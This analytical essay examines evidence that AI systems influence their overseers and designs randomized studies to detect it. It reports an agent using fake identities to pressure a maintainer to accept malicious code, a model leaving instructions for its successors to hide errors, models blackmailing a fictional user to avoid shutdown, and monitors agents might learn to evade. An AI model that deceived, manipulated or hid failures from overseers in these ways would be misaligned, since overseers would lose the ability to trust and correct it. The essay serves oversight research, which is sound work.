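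The systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can supply. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply and began almost immediately, whereas debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI system write at roughly a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Earlier research also supports this explanation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarizes large experiments from 2025, which found that the factual richness of a model's messages mattered more than the model's size or whether it tailored messages to the individual, although studies disagree about the effect of tailoring.

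This matters for overseers because many of them read long reports and explanations written by AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a system with the wrong objectives might persuade the people responsible for auditing it, but their experiments included no auditors. An auditor would usually know more about the subject than a member of the public, expect to find faults and have some way to check the system's claims. Knowledge reduced the systems' lead over human persuaders only from 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue to 5.4 points among those who knew more.

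The experiments also had no correct answer to compare people's views with, because political positions don't have one, so a change of 13 points could mean that people were misled or that they learned something. And because the researchers had instructed the systems to persuade, the results show that current models can change people's minds in conversation, but not that a model would try to change its overseers' minds without such an instruction.

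### An agent's attempt to pressure a maintainer

An incident in July 2026 is evidence of an attempt that nobody requested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring how well seven models solved simulated hacking problems. It gave them internet access and switched off some of the filters that developers use to prevent misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, states that in 10 of 122 runs, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) did things on the real internet that AISI had not authorised.

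In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 proposed adding malicious code to a public open-source project. Anyone can suggest a change to such a project, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent created several fake identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

This is evidence of an attempt to influence a judgment, but not of a change in it. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, as a careful maintainer would, so the fake identities made no difference to the outcome. Similarly, a company that lobbies an agency and loses has not captured it, however improper its methods. AISI warns that only human vigilance prevented success in several of the cases it found. Those near misses are a good reason to improve security, but they did not change anyone's judgment.

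The maintainer also had no say over how Anthropic trained Mythos 5 or whether AISI considered it dangerous. AISI's staff did, and the incident does not suggest that the agent swayed them. They noticed unusual data leaving one of their systems on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour. The unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, but AISI attributes the delay in noticing it to a lack of live monitoring.

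The evidence of intent is stronger here than in the other cases, because a fake identity that vouches for a piece of code has little use except to influence whoever is judging it. AISI writes that the agent deceived people in pursuit of the task, though nobody had told it to. In some runs, an error in the instructions gave agents the false impression that they could not solve the problem by permitted means. In others, agents acted without authorisation even though their instructions were correct.

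To intend to influence a real person, an agent must have some understanding that the person is real. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, calls it "uncertain to what extent the model recognised it was taking actions against real people." The agent was working on an artificial problem and may have treated the maintainer as part of it. AISI described its analysis of this question as mixed and unfinished, and said it planned to have METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, review the incident.

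These counts do not measure how common such behaviour is. Of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI counted, 17 came from Mythos 5 and 2 from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used material it had left behind, so the 10 runs are not 10 independent observations. AISI also chose conditions that members of the public would not encounter.

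### Models that help to test themselves

A model has more opportunity to affect its overseers' judgments when they use it to help make them. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic disclosed that staff working under time pressure had used the model extensively to find and fix faults in the software that tested it and to analyse results. The company acknowledged that "the evaluation process itself increasingly relies on our models" and that a model with harmful goals could interfere with the measurements.

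Anthropic did not think this had been a significant risk. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with coherent and dangerous goals, and that it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. Even if the model has no such goals, the second argument is partly circular, to the extent that the tests ran on software the model had helped to repair.

Still, the disclosure is evidence only of an opportunity. Claude worked on the software because staff asked it to, and Anthropic reported no change that improperly improved the model's results. Such a change would have altered the measurement software rather than anyone's judgment, and an investigator could look for it by comparing the code and results with versions the model had not worked on. The same system card warns that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

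That warning seems more pressing as the amount of code grows. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that people's capacity to review code had become the main constraint at Anthropic. Reviewers who fall behind may approve more than they should. This could happen even if none of the code was misleading, so a rise in careless approvals would not by itself show that Claude had influenced the reviewers.

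Staff opinion has also become more important to Anthropic's decisions. The company's rules required stronger safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher there. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the test scores below which Anthropic had ruled this out, so the company relied mainly on general impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher with the tools then available or expected soon, but some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools.

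METR (2026) reviewed a risk report that Anthropic issued the same month and concluded that the staff survey cited in the report provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in giving well-calibrated answers to them. None of these faults involves influence by the model. But people who work with a model every day are in a similar position to examiners who spend years at one bank, and a small survey of them could not show whether familiarity had changed their standards.

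By September 2026, Anthropic was also using its models to measure how much of its research they did. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company's new R&D Automation Index classifies work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that 26 percent of its AI research and development was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent was at AL3 or above.

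Anthropic has said that its own models made these ratings from internal messages and other records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. A model that favours its own output might give itself credit for leading a task that a person had closely directed. If exactly 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and the models wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share at AL4 would be about 19 percent instead of 26.

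Nothing published about the index shows that the models made such errors. The increase since February is too large to come from a small, constant bias, although the bias might have changed if newer models made the later ratings. A generous rating would not obviously benefit the model either, because Anthropic publishes the index to inform the public about the pace of AI development, and a high figure might lead to closer supervision.

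Much of the day-to-day supervision at Anthropic is also automatic. In August, about 30,000 agents worked at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an online monitor checked every action before it was carried out. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that this monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 to people.

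A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behaved well, or that the monitors missed most of what they should have caught, either because they were badly designed or because the agents had learned what gets past them. We cannot tell from the figures which explanation is right. The figures show that people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, so the company's knowledge of its agents depends heavily on the automatic checks. Raj reports that Anthropic plans to bring in outside evaluators to verify its safety practices.

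Globaia reports that between August and October 2026, METR used internal data, test scores for unreleased models and staff interviews to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR estimated that the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks had about doubled and attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI, with considerable uncertainty. It also found that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers rather than working alone. These estimates do not measure whether the models have changed anyone's judgment of them.

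### The evidence graded

| Evidence | Benchmark of sound judgment | Shift in an overseer's judgment | Action by the system | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment by Wen and colleagues, 2024 | Yes, known correct answers | Yes, but faults in the training make the cause uncertain | Yes, convincing wrong answers | Not tested |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes, OpenAI's published rules | Probable, but nobody has published a measurement | Yes, flattering answers | None shown |
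| Claude Opus 4.6 and its own test software, February 2026 | Possible, by comparison with untouched software | None shown | Yes, but at the request of staff | None shown |
| Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026 | No, because the questions were political | No, because the people persuaded were not overseers | Yes, persuasive messages | The researchers supplied the aim |
| Incident at AISI, July 2026 | Yes, a maintainer should reject malicious code | No, the maintainer refused and was not an overseer | Yes, pressure through fake identities | Probable, but the agent may not have recognised that the people were real |
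| Anthropic's automation index, September 2026 | Partly, a published scale without independent ratings | None shown | Yes, ratings at the company's request | None shown |

No item meets the requirement of intent, because none shows that a system aimed to change its overseers' judgment. The agent in AISI's tests came closest, but it directed its efforts at someone with no authority over it.

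## Designing a test of whether an AI system has shaped its overseers

The most direct way to find out whether an AI system has changed its overseers' judgment is to keep some of them away from it. In the meat plant example, the government assigned auditors at random and a laboratory checked their verdicts. A study of an AI system could work much the same way, except that researchers would randomly choose which auditors work with the system.

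OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) describes a partial precedent from early 2024, a study of whether GPT-4 helped biology experts and students find information about creating biological threats. OpenAI randomly gave half of the participants access to both GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half access to the internet only. GPT-4 made at most a small difference, too small to be conclusive. A study of overseers could use the same comparison, but it would need to measure how they judge the AI system rather than what information they can find.

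Suppose a company employs several hundred auditors to read records of what an AI coding system did and fail any record in which the system connected to the internet without permission. Auditors can judge from the records alone or also question the system about its work. A critic suspects that questioning the system makes auditors too lenient.

### The steps of the study

The researchers first write down the standard, including which connections need permission and what counts as permission. They also write down their main comparison and the result that would count against the critic, and leave a copy with someone outside the company. Otherwise they could look at the verdicts and then decide that the lenient auditors had been right. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 AISI report on tests for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its developers'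 wishes. AISI criticised many of these tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions.

The researchers then randomly assign auditors to work with or without the system. If auditors chose for themselves, those who already trusted AI might be more likely to choose the system, and their leniency would predate their work with it. The analysis should keep all auditors in their assigned groups, even those who stop using the system, because they may be the most suspicious of it.

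After three months, both groups judge the same old records, which the researchers mix in with ordinary work so that nobody takes special care over them. Because the records are the same, one group can't approve more of them just because the system did better work for it. The auditors first judge some records without comment from the system, then others that include its explanations. If the exposed group is more lenient even without the explanations, months of working with the system have changed how its auditors judge. If both groups become more lenient once they see the explanations, the explanations sway people even without long exposure. The researchers also check the records for tampering.

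Judges who have never worked with the system then grade the same records. They have more time and fuller evidence than the auditors had, and they do not know what either group decided. Their grades are used to tell harmful influence from honest learning, since both can produce the same approval rate. In this invented example, 65 of 100 records comply with the rule and 35 break it.

| Auditors | Compliant records approved | Rule-breaking records approved | Total approved |
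|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| With the system, if it taught them something useful | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| With the system, if it made them too lenient | 55 | 10 | 65 |

Auditors who learned from the system might now recognise false alarms that used to fool them. If they also make more mistakes, the researchers have to weigh those against the extra correct approvals.

Having other AI models do the re-grading is risky, although people are slower and more expensive. In the summer of 2026, METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR's researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue,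 watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said that this analysis used models similar to the ones under investigation and was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning. Nobody has suggested that the rogue agents wrote their reasoning to fool METR, but a re-grader that is swayed by the system under test cannot be relied on to correct other graders' verdicts.

Finally, the researchers repeat the comparison after six months and again after a year. Auditors' standards might slip too slowly for the first round to detect, or their early enthusiasm for the system might wear off. The researchers still need the group without the system, because news of an accident or new guidance from managers would affect both groups. If the developer updates the system during the year, the researchers need to record when, because they are then studying a different system.

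### How many auditors it takes

The figures in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose auditors without the system approve 60 percent of records, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 65 percent. They accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80 percent "power"). The number of decisions needed in each group is:

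n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.60 and p₂ is 0.65, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for a 5 percent error rate and 80 percent power. The formula gives about 1,470 decisions in each group.

This assumes that every decision is independent, but an auditor who is strict about one record will tend to be strict about the next. If each auditor makes 20 decisions, and the correlation between decisions by the same auditor is 0.05, the requirement rises by a factor of:

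1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95

Each group then needs about 2,870 decisions, which means about 144 auditors in each group and 288 altogether.

Giving each auditor more records reduces the number of auditors needed, but only to a point. With 100 decisions each, the study would still need 88 auditors in each group, and more decisions per auditor could not reduce this below 74. The study needs enough auditors because a few unusually strict or lenient ones could otherwise produce the result.

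Counting mistaken approvals instead of all approvals can make the study much smaller. In the table above, auditors who became too lenient approved 10 of the 35 rule-breaking records instead of 5, a rise from 14 to 29 percent. Detecting that rise takes about 126 decisions on rule-breaking records in each group. If each auditor judged 20 such records, 13 auditors in each group would be enough, or a few more because the formula is less accurate in small samples. But this works only if the system's effect is that concentrated in the rule-breaking records. Each auditor would also have to judge about 57 records to see 20 that break the rule.

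Many important overseers work in groups too small for a controlled comparison to detect modest effects, such as the 16 employees in Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6. If researchers split 16 people into two groups and gave each person 20 decisions, they could reliably detect a rise in the approval rate from 60 percent only if it reached about 80 percent. Finding no difference would be only weak evidence against smaller effects. Where a single official decides whether to approve a system, researchers have no second group to compare.

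### Substitutes for small teams and single regulators

Alternatively, a regulator could introduce the system at different times in different places. A regulator with 12 regional offices could give it to three of them every four months, in random order, and compare the offices that have it with those still waiting. This would help evaluators avoid mistaking the effect of a nationwide event for the system's effect. But 12 offices is still a small number, staff may talk to colleagues elsewhere, and once every office has the system, none is left for comparison.

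Archived decisions can help when there is only one office or one official to study. Suppose an official approved 120 of 200 applications before the system arrived. Two years later, researchers remove the dates and original verdicts from the same files, and the official judges them again and approves 140. A change that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so researchers can establish that even one person's standards have moved. The cause is much harder to establish, because the official has also had two more years of experience and may have received new instructions. They may also remember some of the files or know how the approved products turned out.

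To help interpret the change, the regulator can ask a reserve panel to judge a sample of the same cases. The panel's members have the same qualifications as the overseers, but the regulator keeps them away from the system. If the panel rejects most of the 20 extra applications and can point to evidence the official overlooked, the official has probably become too lenient. If the panel agrees with the official after seeing all the evidence, the earlier verdicts were probably too strict.

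Panel members who never use AI systems may not know how such systems fail, so the regulator has to train them without letting the system do the training. It may also be hard to find qualified people who have not spent years using a similar model for other work. Three panel members can make the same mistake, so their disagreement with an official is a reason to examine the case but doesn't prove the panel right.

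None of these substitutes is as good as random assignment, but together they could support a fairly strong conclusion. This would be the case, for example, if an official's standards changed only after the system was introduced, the panel disagreed with the new approvals, and officials who had not used the system showed no such change.

### Testing for intent

If the system shifts auditors' judgments, researchers can look for intent by adapting Ward and colleagues' test to vary whether influence would benefit the system. They could give two copies of the system the same work, leading one to believe that the auditor's verdict determines its score and the other to believe that nobody will use the verdict. Suppose the first copy leaves failed tests out of 30 percent of its reports, and the second out of 10 percent. The difference is evidence that the system hides failures partly to win approval.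 The second copy's omissions may be habit or error.

A model may not believe what researchers tell it in a message. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more thorough method, in which researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models further on artificial documents to change the models' beliefs about what a grader rewards. Changing these beliefs matters because a model that wants to please the grader acts just like one that wants to do the task properly, unless it believes that the grader rewards something other than good behaviour.

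Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises Apollo's work with OpenAI as showing that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues. This is closer to evidence of intent than anything in the incidents and experiments described earlier. However, a model can satisfy a grader's existing preferences without changing the grader's judgment, so seeking reward is not the same as seeking influence. The podcast MLST, which interviewed three of the researchers, notes that the results for OpenAI's o3 model come from an intermediate version that had received no safety training.

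Researchers would also need to vary whether the model believes auditors' verdicts can affect its release, as well as whether they affect its score. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a model might want to be deployed, whatever reward it gets. Such a model might flatter auditors just as much when their verdicts had no effect on its score, provided it thought they could still affect its release. If researchers varied only the effect on the score, this flattery would look like a habit rather than an attempt to get deployed.

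Researchers can also use training records to check whether reports that hid failures earned higher rewards than honest ones, and whether intermediate versions of the system hid more failures as training went on. They may also find behaviour that no one thought to test for. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun, during training, to leave instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. This falls short of an attempt to mislead overseers, but an investigator who saw only the finished model might never have learned of it.

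The experiment is less reliable if the system recognises it as a test. A system that hides failures in ordinary work might report them honestly in both conditions, so the researchers would find no difference and wrongly conclude that it had no intention of hiding them. If only one condition looks artificial, recognition can also create a meaningless difference. Researchers can reduce the problem by using real tasks, making both conditions equally unusual and searching the system's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. They should also compare the results with records of ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative about other settings. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) covers the wider debate.

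The opposite mistake is to push a system until it misbehaves and then treat the result as its normal conduct. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers got models to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut them down. According to Transformer, the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. They reasonably argued that such demonstrations reveal real dangers, but the demonstrations cannot show how a system treats its overseers when nobody is steering it.

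### The records, and who could keep them

To make such a study possible, a developer has to keep the right records from the start. Someone else should hold some of them, since the developer may benefit from a finding that its system influenced nobody.

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who could keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The written standard, the planned comparison and the list of who is in each group | Nobody changed the question after seeing the answer | A university or another body outside the company |
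| Each overseer's first verdict, with reasons and time spent | Whether judgments shifted, before managers edited them | The developer or regulator, with a copy for an outside evaluator |
| A log of the system's actions that the system cannot alter | Whether it misinformed the overseer or tampered with the record | An outside evaluator |
| Dates on which each overseer used each version of the system | Which version could have caused a shift | The developer or regulator |
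| Training data, rewards and intermediate versions | Whether training rewarded influence | The developer, with access for an outside evaluator |

First verdicts are easy to lose, as they were when the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency had its examiners delete their drafts.

Investigators also need interviews and experiments to answer some questions that written records leave open. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. METR also proposes that they examine transcripts and interview employees, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

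### The evaluators promised in September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise. Evaluators with that access could hold most of the records above and check whether a company had kept its comparison group away from the system.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

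Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and METR can publish without the company's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say whether it thinks a removal was justified.

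Another of Anthropic's evaluators is less independent. Tom's Guide reports that Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already ran a joint business group with the company, and that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Under the new arrangement, evaluators see much more than before, but readers have to take more of it on trust. METR's first results under it, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), state that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help its competitors. Two weeks earlier, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had worked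 under the older terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing.

OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors.
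- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the company's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training.

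These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and that it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before holding substantive conversations with anyone other than approved staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz sensibly welcomes the assessors and their questions but insists that the promise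 remains unmet.

Some of this work would help to establish whether a system intends to influence its overseers. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. But none of the tasks OpenAI announced is meant to measure whether working with the models has changed its employees' judgment. An assessor who wanted to find out would depend heavily on those employees, but under a rule Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

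The system could also influence embedded evaluators, who are overseers too. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. Like long-serving bank examiners, evaluators may grow close to the company's staff, and they will also use the company's models. Evaluation organisations could rotate their embedded staff and have colleagues who have never worked inside the company re-grade a sample of the evaluators' conclusions.

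### Faults that would void a finding

A finding that the system influenced its overseers should not stand if:

- the researchers chose the standard, or the comparison, after seeing the verdicts;
- overseers chose for themselves whether to use the system;
- the two groups judged different cases;
- the researchers counted only approvals, and never checked whether the extra ones were mistakes;
- for a claim of intent, the researchers had instructed or pressured the system to influence people.

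A finding that it did not influence them should not stand if:

- the study had too few overseers to detect an effect that would matter;
- overseers in the comparison group used the system anyway, or relied on colleagues who did;
- overseers knew which cases were part of the test and took more care over them;
- the people or models that re-graded the cases had already come under the system's influence;
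- the study ended before slow changes could appear;
- the developer chose which cases or employees the researchers could see;
- for a claim that the system had no intent, the system recognised the test.
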